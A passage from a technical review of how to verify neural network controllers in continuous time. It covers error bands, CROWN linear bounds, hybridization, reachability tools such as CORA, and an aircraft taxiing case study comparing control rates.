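However, a band fitted to samples is not guaranteed to contain the true error. For a given line, the range of sampled errors lies within the range of true errors, so the band is either exactly right or too narrow. In the worked example, suppose the analyst samples the network at 0.6, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.4. Regression gives the line −0.5x − 0.35, and all four errors have size 0.05, which suggests a band of ±0.05. But the true error is −0.15 at x = 1 and 0.1 at both ends of the region.

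More samples help, but for a ReLU network the largest errors usually lie at isolated points. The difference between the network and a line is itself piecewise linear, so its largest and smallest values occur at corners of the exact pieces or of the region. Random samples come close to these corners without hitting them. A band fitted to samples therefore needs a separate proof, and ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues use open-loop verifiers to provide it.

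Regression also minimises the average squared error rather than the width of the band. With dense, evenly spread samples on the region from 0.5 to 1.5, it finds the line with the narrowest band, but only because the kink is exactly in the middle. On the region from 0.75 to 1.75, its band is 12.5% wider than necessary.

### Certified upper and lower planes

The third way is to compute a piece and a valid band together. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced CROWN, which finds two linear functions of the input, one that is never below the network's output and one that is never above it. It first bounds the input y of each ReLU over the region. If the bounds l and u have the same sign, the ReLU stays on or off and is exactly linear. If l is negative and u positive, two straight lines enclose the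 ReLU:

ay ≤ ReLU(y) ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l),  for any a from 0 to 1.

CROWN then works backward from the output to the input and replaces each ReLU by one of its lines. For the upper bound on the output, it uses the upper line for each ReLU that raises the output and the lower line for each ReLU that reduces it. For the lower bound, it makes the opposite choices.

In the worked example, the first ReLU is always on, so it equals x + 1. The input of the second, x − 1, runs from −0.5 to 0.5. Its upper line is 0.5(x − 1) + 0.25, and with a = 0.5 its lower line is 0.5(x − 1). Adding up the terms gives

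−0.5x − 0.5 ≤ N(x) ≤ −0.5x − 0.25.

This is the same enclosure as before, −0.5x − 0.375 ± 0.125, but this calculation proves that it holds for every state in the region.

The two planes are parallel because both lines for the second ReLU have the same slope. An older method, Fast-Lin, always makes this choice. CROWN can also choose the lower line's slope, a, to minimise the area between that line and the ReLU. Zhang and colleagues used CROWN to prove how much an image can change without altering a classifier's answer, and choosing a this way increased the guaranteed amount by up to 26%.

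The rule can be a bad choice for an error band. In the example, it gives a = 1, and the lower bound on N becomes the constant −1. The gap between the two bounds is then 0.5 at one end of the region and zero at the other. The area between them is the same as before, but a band of constant width must cover the widest gap, so it is as wide as the plain output interval. Planes with a small maximum gap are therefore better for the form Kx + b + U.

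Certified bands can also be much too wide, because CROWN bounds each ReLU separately and the gaps between the upper and lower bounds add up. For example, the network ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x) equals −x, so regression on [−1, 1] finds −x with no error. Equal-slope bounds give −x ± 0.5, because each of the two ReLUs contributes a gap of 0.5 even though their errors cancel.

For a network with m layers of n neurons, the computing time grows in proportion to m²n³. In 2018, Zhang and colleagues could bound a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core, while an exact verifier could take hours on a network of 300. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) describes how the method has developed since. Its successor, the verifier alpha-beta-CROWN, which also adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent, won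 that year's competition. It seems natural to adjust the slopes in the same way to narrow a band, rather than to prove one particular property.

### Splitting regions to narrow the band

Smaller regions allow narrower bands, but how fast the bands narrow depends on the function's shape. Over an interval of width h, the best line through a smooth curve has an error of at most h²/16 times the largest second derivative. At a kink where the slope changes by s, the best line has an error of at most sh/8. The table compares the network from the worked example with the smooth function x² when the region from 0.5 to 1.5 is split into equal parts. An odd number of parts puts the kink in the middle of one part, where it causes the largest error.

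| Number of parts | Widest band, network with a kink | Widest band, x² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±0.125 | ±0.125 |
| 3 | ±0.042 | ±0.014 |
| 9 | ±0.014 | ±0.0015 |
| 27 | ±0.0046 | ±0.00017 |

The network's error band is zero in every part except the one with the kink. But a network with thousands of pieces may have many kinks in one region. If each kink changes the slope only slightly, the network probably looks like a smooth curve at that scale, and the band shrinks at nearly the faster rate until the regions are about as small as the network's exact linear pieces.

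Asarin and colleagues prove similar rates in n dimensions. They divide the state space into simplices, which are triangles in two dimensions and tetrahedra in three, and make the linear model agree with the original function at the corners. With corners at most h apart in each coordinate, they bound the error by

- 2nλh/(n + 1), if the function changes by at most λ times the distance between two states;
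- Kn²h²/(2(n + 1)²), if the function has second derivatives, where K here bounds their combined size.

At its creases, a ReLU network meets only the first condition, and the first formula is too crude to be useful there. In the worked example, with n, λ and h all equal to 1, the formula gives a band of ±1, four times as wide as the plain output interval. Methods for networks therefore measure or certify the error on each region instead of deriving it from a general formula.

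The number of regions grows exponentially with the dimension. Making a band ten times narrower at a crease requires cells with sides a tenth as long, which means 100 times as many cells in two dimensions and 10,000 times as many in four. Where the function is smooth, 10 times as many are enough in two dimensions and 100 times as many in four. Asarin and colleagues also cut each n-dimensional cube into n! simplices, which multiplies the number of regions by 2 in two dimensions, 24 in four and 720 in six. They also describe a version that keeps the cubes whole, but its formulas contain products of state variables, so the resulting models are no longer linear. Creating regions only where the computed trajectories go reduces the computation needed for either version.

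In the method of ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues, smaller cells narrow the error band only up to a point, because the abstraction region must also contain the states that trajectories pass through during an analysis step. If the state moves at speed 1 and the step lasts 0.4 seconds, the region is at least 0.4 wide, even for a tiny cell. Narrowing the band further requires a shorter analysis step, which means rounding more often.

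A narrower band makes the reachable set more accurate in proportion. Let π be the largest error that the replacement can cause in the rate of change of the state, and let λ limit how sharply the loop's true rate of change varies with the state. Asarin and colleagues prove that two trajectories from the same starting state, one of the original system and one of its replacement, are at most

(π/λ)(exp(λt) − 1)

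apart after time t. Reducing π to a tenth also reduces this bound to a tenth. The bound grows quickly with time, from 1.7π after one second to about 22,000π after ten when λ = 1, but it is pessimistic for systems that settle down. If the original system draws all nearby states into some set and keeps them there, the replacement has such a set too. With a small enough π, this set extends beyond the original one by as little as the analyst wants.

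### Hybridization and conformant modelling

The idea of covering a complicated function with simple local models predates its use for neural networks. Asarin and colleagues call it *hybridization* because the resulting system is hybrid, combining continuous motion with discrete switches between models as it crosses from region to region. They tested it on an oscillator and an electronic filter circuit, using tools built for linear dynamics.

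They replace the whole right-hand side of the differential equation, whereas ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues replace only the network and leave the plant's equations unchanged, so the aircraft's heading still changes at the rate tan(Kx + b + w). The error band then covers only the error from approximating the network, but the reachability tool has to handle a nonlinear plant.

ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues describe the error band as a form of *conformant synthesis*, an idea from the modelling of physical machines. *Reachset conformance testing of hybrid automata* (Roehm, Oehlerking and colleagues, 2016) introduced reachset conformance so that safety proofs about a simplified model would carry over to the real system. It requires every output of the real system to lie in the model's reachable set. Liu and colleagues use this condition to build models of robots from test data. They search for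 the model parameters and disturbance sets that make the reachable sets as small as possible while containing every measurement. *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks* (2024) extends the approach to robots that make and break contact with objects, where the model must also include the conditions for switching.

The inclusion N(x) in Kx + b + U is a stronger requirement than reachset conformance. It must hold at each state, so every true trajectory is also a trajectory of the model. Asarin and colleagues note that properties beyond safety therefore carry over from the model to the true system. For example, if every trajectory of the model eventually reaches a goal, so does every true trajectory.

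A robot model's conformance is tested against a finite number of measurements, so the next test could always fall outside the model. An error band fitted to sampled network outputs has the same weakness. But the network's weights are known, so a verifier can in principle prove that the band contains the network's output for every state in the region. For the taxiing aircraft, such a proof would cover the generated camera images, and real ones only so far as the generator reproduces them.

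## Computing reachable sets of the closed loop in continuous time

Replacing the network with a linear piece and its error band turns the closed loop into a differential equation with a bounded disturbance. If the plant is linear, the solutions have a formula, and evaluating it with set arithmetic gives the reachable sets. A nonlinear plant needs one more approximation. In both cases, the result is valid only if the states stay inside the abstraction region for the whole analysis step, which a tool can check only after computing the reachable set.

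### Linear plants

A linear plant has the form x' = Ax + Bu, where A and B are fixed matrices. Substituting u = Kx + b + w gives

x' = (A + BK)x + Bb + Bw,  with w(t) in U at every time t.

Write M for A + BK. The solution uses the matrix exponential,

exp(Mt) = I + Mt + (Mt)²/2! + (Mt)³/3! + …,

which plays the same role here as the ordinary exponential does for one variable. Without the terms in b and w, a state x(0) would move to exp(Mt)x(0). To include them, multiply the state by exp(−Mt) and differentiate:

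d/dt [exp(−Mt)x(t)] = exp(−Mt)(x'(t) − Mx(t)) = exp(−Mt)B(b + w(t)).

The right-hand side no longer contains x. Integrating from 0 to t and multiplying by exp(Mt) gives

x(t) = exp(Mt)x(0) + ∫₀ᵗ exp(M(t − s))B(b + w(s)) ds.

This is the variation of constants formula. The closed loop propagates the effect of the disturbance at time s over the remaining time t − s.

The starting state and the disturbance vary independently, so the reachable set is a sum of two sets:

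R(t) = exp(Mt)X₀ ⊕ V(t).

V(t) contains every value that the integral can take when w(s) stays in U. The symbol ⊕ is the Minkowski sum, which adds every member of one set to every member of the other. Zonotopes suit this formula well. A tool can apply a matrix to a zonotope by multiplying the centre and each generator by the matrix, and can add two zonotopes by adding their centres and joining their lists of generators.

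In the running example, the plant is x' = u, the starting states lie between 0.9 and 1.1, and the piece is −0.5x − 0.375 ± 0.125, so M is −0.5. After 0.2 seconds, the factor exp(−0.1) shrinks the starting interval to [0.814, 0.995]. The constant −0.375 shifts it down by 0.071, and the error band adds 0.024 on each side, which gives [0.719, 0.948]. An analysis that allows any command in the plain output interval, from −1 to −0.5, gives [0.7, 1.0]. The true set is [0.737, 0.905].

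A state that starts at 0.9 reaches the lower end, 0.719, if the disturbance stays at −0.125. In the real loop, the error along the trajectory from 0.9 starts at −0.075 and rises to 0.007, so the state falls only to 0.737.

The slope K matters more over longer times. After t seconds, the band contributes 0.25(1 − exp(−t/2)) on each side with the sloped piece, which never exceeds 0.25, while the plain interval contributes 0.25t, which grows without limit. In general, the accumulated disturbance stays bounded if every eigenvalue of A + BK has a negative real part. This is the standard test of whether a linear controller stabilises a linear plant, so a well-fitted K lets the analysis account for the controller's stabilising effect.

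Good tools can compute the reachable set of such a linear model almost exactly. Wetzlinger, Kochdumper and colleagues (2022), in *Fully-Automated Verification of Linear Systems Using Inner- and Outer-Approximations of Reachable Sets*, describe an algorithm that tunes its own settings until the computed set is within a chosen distance of the exact one. It also extracts an inner-approximation, which can prove that a linear system is unsafe. That proof would not hold for the network's loop, because the linear model can reach states that the real loop cannot, such as 0.72 after 0.2 seconds in the running example.

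Maler (2014), in *Algorithmic Verification of Continuous and Hybrid Systems*, notes that adding a model of how quickly disturbances can vary can rule out unrealistically fast ones and so tighten the reachable set. This makes the system larger, and applying it to an error band would first require proving a limit on how fast the network's error changes.

### Covering every moment of a step

The formula gives the reachable set at a single time t, but a safety proof has to cover all the times in between. Wetzlinger and colleagues describe the usual procedure for the part of the motion that does not depend on the disturbance:

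1. Compute the set at the end of the step.
2. Join it to the starting set by taking the convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains both. This would be enough if every trajectory were a straight line.
3. Enlarge the result to allow for the curvature of the trajectories.

The taxiing aircraft shows why the third step is necessary. It drifted outward by 22 centimetres and came back, starting and ending at the same distance from the centre line, so the convex hull contains only that distance and misses the drift.

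*Scalable Reachability Analysis of Linear Continuous Systems with Property-Driven Time-Step Adaptation* gives an explicit formula for the enlargement. Over a step of length δ and without inputs, every trajectory of x' = Mx stays inside the convex hull of X₀ and exp(Mδ)X₀ ⊕ E. Here E is a box centred on zero, whose half-widths are

(δ²/2! · I + δ³/3! · |M| + δ⁴/4! · |M|² + …) a.

|M| is the matrix M with all its entries made positive. The vector a holds the largest size of each coordinate of M²x over the starting set. Since M²x is the acceleration of the state, the leading term is the familiar ½ × acceleration × time².

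If a state circles the origin at one radian per second from (1, 0), its arc over a 0.5-second step bulges 0.031 beyond the straight line between its ends. The formula adds 0.128 in the first coordinate and 0.021 in the second. With a 0.25-second step, the bulge is 0.008 and the formula adds 0.031 and 0.003. The formula adds more than necessary, but halving the step cuts its main term to about a quarter.

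A similar box accounts for the disturbance. In the running example, the states only decrease, so the exact enclosure for the full 0.2 seconds is [0.719, 1.1], the hull of the first and last intervals. The general formula, which does not use this fact, gives [0.703, 1.1].

A tool can divide an analysis step into many short substeps to keep these enlargements small. If it simplified the set after every substep and continued from the simplified version, the errors would multiply, like those of the boxes drawn around a rotating square. Maler credits Colas Le Guernic with a way around this. After k substeps of length δ, the reachable set is

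exp(kMδ)X₀ ⊕ exp((k − 1)Mδ)V(δ) ⊕ … ⊕ exp(Mδ)V(δ) ⊕ V(δ).

Each set has the same disturbance terms as the previous one, plus one more, so the tool can keep the terms separate and simplify only a copy of their sum when it needs to compare the set. A first implementation handled 1,000 steps of a system with 200 state variables in under two minutes. In the closed loop, keeping the terms separate allows short substeps without accumulating rounding error, as long as the same linear piece applies. Changing to another piece changes M, so later sets can no longer share the earlier sum.

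The substeps can also differ in length. *Scalable Reachability Analysis* describes an algorithm that takes the largest substep that still lets it prove safety. If the enclosure touches the unsafe set, the algorithm goes back one substep and tries a shorter one. It prepares substeps of doubling lengths in advance. Since exp(2Mδ) is the square of exp(Mδ), it computes only one matrix exponential from scratch.

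### Nonlinear plants

The taxiing aircraft obeys p' = 5 sin θ and θ' = tan(Kx + b + w), which remain nonlinear even after a linear piece replaces the network. The effects of the starting state and the disturbance no longer simply add up, and the image of a zonotope is generally not a zonotope. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues used the reachability tool CORA for this case. *CORA Manual*, by Althoff, Kochdumper and colleagues, describes the tool's 2026 version. CORA's built-in class for neural network controllers covers only sampled control. Its general method for nonlinear systems works in continuous time but requires a smooth right-hand side, which the aircraft's equations have after the replacement.

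CORA's basic approach is *conservative linearisation*, which covers a nonlinear function with a linear one plus an error, much as the linear piece covers the network. Althoff, Stursberg and Buss, in *Reachability Analysis of Nonlinear Systems with Uncertain Parameters using Conservative Linearization*, set out the mathematics. Let z be the state and the disturbance combined in one vector, and g(z) the right-hand side of the differential equation. Taylor's theorem around a point z* gives, for each coordinate i,

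gᵢ(z) = gᵢ(z*) + ∇gᵢ(z*) · (z − z*) + ½(z − z*)ᵀHᵢ(ξ)(z − z*).

The first two terms form a linear system, to which the methods above apply. The last term is the *remainder*. Hᵢ is the matrix of second derivatives of gᵢ, and ξ is an unknown point between z* and z. If the j-th coordinate of z is never more than γⱼ from that of z*, the size of the remainder is at most

½ γᵀ max|Hᵢ| γ,

where the maximum is over all the values z can take. The tool adds an interval of this size to the linear system as a further disturbance.

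The remainder is small when the set is small. For p' = 5 sin θ linearised at 10 degrees, it is at most 0.6 millimetres per second for headings between 8 and 12 degrees, and at most about 17.5 millimetres per second for headings between 0 and 20 degrees.

The bound on the remainder depends on which states the system can reach during the step, and these states depend on the remainder. CORA therefore starts with an assumed set of errors, computes the reachable set with those errors, and bounds the remainder over the states in that set. If the bound lies inside the assumed set, CORA computes the final reachable set with the tighter bound. If not, it enlarges the assumed set and tries again. After several failures, it splits the set of states and analyses the parts separately.

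The running example shows how this works if the plant is x' = u − 0.1x² instead of x' = u. Around the point 1,

−0.1x² = 0.1 − 0.2x − 0.1(x − 1)²,

and the last term is the remainder. Over the starting states it lies between −0.001 and 0, which can serve as a first guess. With this guess, the model reaches states as low as 0.708 within 0.2 seconds. There the remainder is about −0.0086, so the guess fails. With a guess of −0.01 to 0, the lowest state is 0.706 and the remainder is still about −0.0086, so the guess holds. The reachable set after 0.2 seconds is [0.706, 0.928].

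Althoff, Stursberg and Buss prove that their bound is smallest when the point z* is the centre of all the values that occur during the step. They don't know this centre in advance, so they start from the centre of the initial set and move it forward by half a step. In the example, this moves the point from 1 to about 0.9 and cuts the largest remainder from 0.0086 to 0.004.

The computing time grows moderately with the number of state variables. On a chain of water tanks, Althoff, Stursberg and Buss needed 18 seconds for six variables and 12 minutes for 30. Strong nonlinearity is harder to handle because it bends the reachable set into shapes a zonotope fits badly. For such systems, the CORA manual recommends approximating the dynamics with polynomials instead of linear functions.

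### Finding an abstraction region

The linear piece raises the same difficulty as the remainder. It has to hold wherever the states go during an analysis step, but the tool can compute where they go only once it has a piece. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem. Their algorithm does the following for each cell of the grid:

1. Simulate the closed loop from random states in the cell, enclose the start and end points in a region, and enlarge the region by a percentage called the bloating factor.
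2. Fit a linear piece and its error band to the network's outputs in the region.
3. Run the reachability tool with this piece and band. It returns the cells that the loop can be in at the end of the step and those it can pass through on the way. For each final cell, add an edge to the cell graph.
4. Check whether the states passed through on the way all lie inside the region.
5. If they do not, multiply the bloating factor by a fixed number and repeat everything from the first step.

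In the running example with the original plant, the simulations start between 0.9 and 1.1 and end between 0.737 and 0.905, so the region around them is [0.737, 1.1]. Without enlargement, the line with the narrowest band on this region is −0.725x − 0.239, with a band of ±0.036. The computed reachable set then extends down to 0.727, which is outside the region, so the check fails. This is expected because the computed set is larger than the true one, and a region drawn tightly around the true set leaves no room for the difference.

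Enlarging the region by 0.02 on each side, to [0.717, 1.12], gives the piece −0.702x − 0.256 with a band of ±0.042. The computed states now range from 0.727 to 1.1 during the step, so the check succeeds. The reachable set at the end of the step is [0.727, 0.916], which is tighter than the [0.719, 0.948] obtained with the region [0.5, 1.5].

For a nonlinear plant, step 3 includes CORA's own loop of guesses about the remainder. This inner loop makes sure that the linearised plant, together with the remainder, covers the behaviour of the nonlinear plant, while the outer loop makes sure that the linear piece applies to every state reached.

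The published algorithm adds edges to the cell graph before it checks the region, and does not remove them if the check fails. The extra edges only add possible moves, so they cannot make the method unsound, but they can prevent a proof of safety. Adding the edges only after a successful check would avoid this. The algorithm also uses the intermediate cells for the check but does not record them in the graph, so the graph describes the loop only at the ends of analysis steps. To prove that the loop is safe at every moment, the analyst must also compare the intermediate cells with the unsafe set, which takes little extra work because the tool has already computed them.

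### Why the containment check is enough

The tool computes the reachable set assuming that the piece is valid, and then uses that set to show that it was. This is sound, though it may look circular, because a trajectory cannot leave the region without first passing through states where the piece still holds.

Let γ be the abstraction region, including its boundary, and let S be the computed set of all states the linear model can reach at any time during the step. If S lies inside γ without touching its boundary, then every true trajectory from the starting cell stays in S, and therefore in γ, for the whole step.

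To prove this, suppose some true trajectory x(t) leaves γ before the step ends. Let T be the last time up to which it has always been in γ. Up to time T, the network's output N(x(t)) lies in Kx(t) + b + U, so x(t) is also a trajectory of the linear model. S therefore contains x(T). But S does not touch the boundary of γ, so x(T) is strictly inside γ. Because the trajectory is continuous, it stays in γ for a short time after T, which contradicts the choice of T.

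The proof needs four conditions:

- The error band covers the network's error at every state in γ, not just at the samples.
- S covers every moment of the step. A check of the final set alone would miss a trajectory that leaves γ and returns, as the drifting aircraft might.
- The tool computes S as if the linear piece held everywhere, and does not cut S off at the boundary of γ. If it did, the check would succeed every time.
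- The true trajectories are continuous, which they are for any plant described by an ordinary differential equation.

The published check allows S to touch the boundary of γ. It still guarantees that trajectories stay in γ if γ is a box and the plant and network are Lipschitz, meaning there is a limit on how sharply their outputs can change. The proof uses a modified controller that agrees with the network inside γ. Outside γ, it outputs Kx + b plus the network's error at the nearest point of γ. This error is always in U, so S contains the modified loop's trajectories, which therefore never leave γ. Inside γ the modified loop and the true loop are the same, and a Lipschitz differential equation has only one trajectory from each starting state, so the true trajectories stay in γ too.

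Nothing guarantees that the search for a region will succeed. A larger region usually has a wider error band, which makes the computed set larger, and the set may outgrow the region again. Suppose the plant is x' = u and the piece is constant, equal to the network's output at the centre of the region. Let the region extend a distance ρ to each side, and let λ be the steepest slope of the network, so that its output differs from the piece by at most λρ. If the constant command alone moves the state at speed v, then a state that starts within r of the centre is at most r + h(v + λρ) away from it after h seconds. This is less than ρ if hλ is below 1 and

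ρ > (r + hv)/(1 − hλ).

With r = 0.1, v = 1, λ = 1 and h = 0.2, any region that extends more than 0.375 to each side is large enough. If hλ is 1 or more, this estimate does not guarantee that any region will work, however large. A sloped piece may still work, and so may a constant one if the network's output levels off. But for some plants no bounded region can work. For example, with the plant x' = x² + u and a controller that outputs zero, a state that starts at 1 goes to infinity within one second.

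The published algorithm sets no limit on the number of attempts, so it would run forever in such a case. An implementation can stop after a fixed number of attempts and, without losing soundness, shorten the analysis step, split the cell or mark the cell as possibly unsafe.

### Switching pieces at borders instead

Another way to use many linear pieces is to give each one its own region, without overlaps, and to switch pieces whenever a trajectory crosses a border, as in the hybridization of Asarin and colleagues. The result is a *hybrid automaton* with one mode for each region. Its guards, the conditions that determine when it can change modes, are the borders between regions. To analyse the automaton, a tool computes the reachable set in one mode, intersects it with the guard, and uses the intersection as the starting set for the next mode.

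The regions can be smaller than overlapping ones, so the error bands can be narrower. Using a network's exact pieces removes the error band. In the running example, these pieces are −1 above x = 1 and −x below it, and an automaton that uses them can reproduce the true set, [0.737, 0.905].

However, crossings take a lot of computation. The states that start between 1 and 1.1 reach the border at times spread over 0.1 seconds. With substeps of 0.01 seconds, about ten consecutive sets meet the guard, and each can start a separate computation in the next mode. Maler explains that tools therefore merge such sets, which adds states the system cannot reach. A set that moves almost parallel to a border can meet it repeatedly. Near a corner of a grid, a set can enter many regions at once, because 2ⁿ cells meet at each corner in n dimensions. In Maler's judgment, this makes hybridization on a fixed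 grid impractical beyond three dimensions.

The CORA manual likewise calls the intersection with guards the most challenging part of analysing hybrid automata, and lists seven methods for computing it. One of them, "pancake", scales the speed of the dynamics in proportion to the distance from the guard, so that states slow as they approach it. This flattens the reachable set just before it reaches the guard, so that it can often cross the guard in a single step.

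Fitted pieces cause a further problem because neighbouring pieces can give different outputs at their shared border. Suppose a network outputs −x near zero, and an analyst replaces it with its output intervals, 0 to 1 on the region from −1 to 0 and −1 to 0 on the region from 0 to 1. At the border, the left model can push the state to the right, and the right model can push it back. The automaton can then switch between the two models any number of times in an arbitrarily short time. With two or more state variables, the state can also *slide* along the border while the automaton switches. A tool that follows every switch may never finish the step.

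Exact pieces of a ReLU network do not cause sliding, because the network's output is continuous across the borders between them. Fitted pieces could easily cause sliding in the taxiing problem, because the controller steers the aircraft towards the centre line, and a symmetric grid with an even number of cells has a border exactly there.

Overlapping regions avoid both problems because the analysis changes pieces at fixed times rather than at borders. An aircraft that crosses the centre line several times during an analysis step keeps the same piece throughout. However, each region is larger and has a wider error band. In the running example, the overlapping-region algorithm gives a set 0.189 wide, compared with 0.168 for the exact automaton, and needs no intersections.

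Maler describes a dynamic form of hybridization that also uses overlapping regions. The tool builds a region around the current set and computes until the set leaves it, then undoes the last step and builds a new region around the set. *Scalable Static Hybridization Methods for Analysis of Nonlinear Systems* is closer to the 2024 algorithm. It uses quick simulations to decide where regions are needed, changes models mostly at fixed times, and adds error modes to the automaton to confirm that the states stay inside their regions.

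The dynamic form creates regions only where the trajectories go, but it must create them in sequence because each depends on the previously computed set. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues instead prepare a piece for every cell of the grid. This can take many more pieces, but the cells are independent, so a computer can process them in parallel and reuse the results for any starting set.

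## The aircraft taxiing experiment

ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues tested their method on the taxiing aircraft from the earlier examples, which Katz and colleagues had already verified with a controller that updates once per second. The experiment compared continuous actuation with sampled control at 1, 2, 10 and 100 Hz.

### The aircraft and its steering

At a constant speed v and a steering angle φ, the aircraft's distance p from the centre line and its heading error θ change at the rates

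p' = v sin θ,  θ' = (v/L) tan φ,

where v is 5 metres per second and L, the distance between the front and back wheels, is 5 metres. Since v/L is 1 per second, a steering angle of 10 degrees turns the aircraft by about 10 degrees per second.

The controller applies its steering rule to the network's estimates of p and θ:

φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ,

with p in metres and both angles in degrees. The first term steers the aircraft towards the centre line and the second straightens it out. An aircraft 5 metres from the line with no heading error gets a steering angle of −3.7 degrees.

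The control rate has little effect on this loop's behaviour. With perfect estimates and small angles, deviations from the centre line shrink by about 20% per second under continuous actuation and about 23% per second at 1 Hz. Any large difference in the verified share between control rates must therefore come mainly from the analysis.

The equations leave out wind, changes of speed and tyre slip. *GUARDIAN* (2026), which describes a safety filter for systems that rely on cameras, uses a similar taxiing problem but adds disturbances of up to 2 centimetres in position and 0.01 radians in heading every 0.1 seconds.

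### Replacing the camera with a generator

The images come from a virtual camera on the right wing of a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan in the flight simulator X-Plane 11. Software reduces each colour image from 200 × 360 pixels to 8 × 16 greyscale pixels, so the network receives 128 numbers.

Verification requires a description of the possible inputs, but nobody can write a formula for which sets of 128 numbers look like a runway. Katz and colleagues replace the camera with a *generator* from a conditional generative adversarial network. A second network is trained to distinguish generated images from real ones, and the generator is trained to make it misclassify them. The training data were 10,000 simulator images taken along a 200-metre stretch of one runway, with positions up to 11 metres from the centre line and headings up to 30 degrees from it.

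The generator takes p, θ and two *latent variables* as input. The latter vary the image for a given state. A real camera also produces different images for the same state, because the dashes of the centre line move through the picture as the aircraft rolls forward.

The first generator used convolutional layers, which most verifiers of the time could not handle, so Katz and colleagues trained a plain ReLU network with four hidden layers of 256 units to imitate it. They also tried training a small generator of this kind directly against the discriminating network, but it seemed to produce only images of the gaps between the dashes. The imitation network often produced visible artefacts when a latent variable was close to −1 or 1, the ends of its training range, so they limited both variables to between −0.8 and 0.8.

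Joining the generator to the controller turns the images into values in a hidden layer, which reduces the verification problem from 128 inputs to four. According to Brix and colleagues, the joined network has about 203,000 parameters. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still includes it as a benchmark.

### The 1 Hz baseline

Katz and colleagues set out to prove that the aircraft stays on the runway, whose edges are 10 metres from the centre line, and that the controller guides it towards the centre.

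For each cell of their 128 × 128 grid, a verifier bounded the steering angle over all states in the cell and all allowed values of the latent variables. It kept splitting the inputs into smaller boxes until its answer was within 0.0001 of the true extreme. The aircraft's next position and heading then satisfy

p ≤ p_max + vΔt sin θ_max,  θ ≤ θ_max + (v/L)Δt tan φ_max,

and the lower bounds have the same form. The largest inputs give the largest outputs because the sine and the tangent both increase over the range of angles that occur.

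Katz and colleagues hold each command for one second and replace the differential equation with a formula that updates the state every 0.05 seconds. They also ignore the dependency between state and control when computing their bounds.

Their analysis still proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position on it, provided the heading error is reasonably small. The undecided states on the runway were close to an edge, with the aircraft pointing outward. For the second property, Katz and colleagues started from all states within 10 metres and 10 degrees of the centre line. The reachable set shrank to a small region around the centre line and stopped changing after 16 seconds. For the same test, ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues report 20 seconds for both the baseline and their own 1 Hz version, and Cai and colleagues report 22 seconds.

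### Forward and backward search

ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues also used a grid of 16,384 cells. On the state space Cai and colleagues describe, which extends 11 metres and 30 degrees on either side of zero, each cell is 17.2 centimetres wide and 0.47 degrees high.

A *forward search* tests whether the controller guides the aircraft towards the centre line. It starts with all cells that overlap the starting set, replaces them with all their successors in the cell graph, and repeats this until the set of cells stops changing. The final set maps into itself, so an aircraft inside it at the end of one step will be inside it at the end of every later step.

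The forward result does not prove that the aircraft stays on the runway, because some starting states are too close to the edge. An aircraft that starts 10 metres from the centre line and points 10 degrees outward drifts about 40 centimetres off the runway before it turns back.

A *backward search* checks whether the aircraft could leave the runway. It first marks the cells that are off the runway or have successors there. It then repeatedly marks every cell with an edge into a marked cell, until no more can be marked. An aircraft that starts in an unmarked cell stays on the runway indefinitely. Marked cells are undecided, because some edges in the graph represent moves that the aircraft cannot make.

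The cell graph records only the states at the ends of steps, so neither search can detect an aircraft that leaves the runway and returns within one step.

In this system, with perfect estimates and one-second steps, an aircraft that is on the runway at the start and end of a step can be at most about 10 centimetres off it in between. This is less than the width of a cell, so including the intermediate states would probably change the verified shares very little.

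### Results by control rate

ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues modified their method to analyse sampled control. They allowed any steering angle within fixed bounds for each cell and passed the aircraft's differential equation to CORA. The backward search then gave the following results for staying on the runway.

| Control | Verified share of cells |
|---|---|
| 1 Hz | 90% |
| 2 Hz | 89% |
| 10 Hz | 76% |
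| 100 Hz | 0% |
| Continuous | 84% |

The 84% figure relies on the fitted error bands being correct, which verifiers could neither prove nor disprove for about 80% of the cells. A rerun with wider bands gave 83%.

The forward search started from states within 9 metres and 10 degrees of the centre line and showed a similar pattern. The final set grew rapidly as the control rate rose from 1 to 10 Hz, but shrank to a small area under continuous actuation. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues show these sets as pictures and give no cell counts.

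The paper describes the percentages as shares of the state space, but 90% is too high for that if the grid extends to 11 metres and the runway ends at 10. Only 116 of the 128 columns of cells would then lie wholly on the runway, which limits the share to 90.6%. Some of those cells are also unsafe. For example, an aircraft 9 metres from the centre line that points 30 degrees outward leaves the runway before the controller can turn it around. A rough calculation, assuming perfect estimates, puts such states at about 4% of the grid. The percentages may refer only to cells on the runway, or the analysis may have treated the limits of the grid as the edges of the runway.

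Under either reading, the same calculation suggests that no correct analysis could verify more than about 96% at 1 Hz or 95% under continuous actuation. The 1 Hz analysis is within about 6 percentage points of its limit, and the continuous one is within about 11. At 100 Hz, nearly every undecided cell is probably safe.

### Why the share falls to zero at 100 Hz

The zero follows from the cell size. The calculation below, which is not in the paper, assumes perfect estimates and the grid described above.

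In one 10-millisecond control period, an aircraft pointing 30 degrees away from the centre line moves 2.5 centimetres sideways, about a seventh of a cell's width. The largest steering angle anywhere on the grid, about 21 degrees, turns the aircraft by 0.22 degrees, about half a cell's height, in the same time. No state can therefore move a whole cell in either direction during that period.

If all the states in a cell point to the right, those at its right-hand border cross into the next column within one period. Some of them stay in the same row, because the controller cannot steer them a full cell height in that time. The cell graph must therefore include an edge to the neighbouring cell on the right with the same range of headings. The same is true of every other cell in the row.

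The graph thus contains a path on which the aircraft moves one column to the right every period without turning, until it leaves the runway. This path implies a sideways speed of 17 metres per second, more than three times the aircraft's actual speed. Cells in which the aircraft points left have a similar path to the left edge. With an even number of rows, no row straddles a heading error of zero, so every cell has a path off the runway and the backward search marks them all.

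The controller can rule out such a path only where it turns the aircraft by at least one cell height per period. The table gives the steering angle this requires and the distance from the centre line at which the controller would command that angle for an aircraft parallel to the line.

| Control rate | Steering angle needed | Distance from centre line | Verified share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Hz | 0.47° | 0.6 m | 90% |
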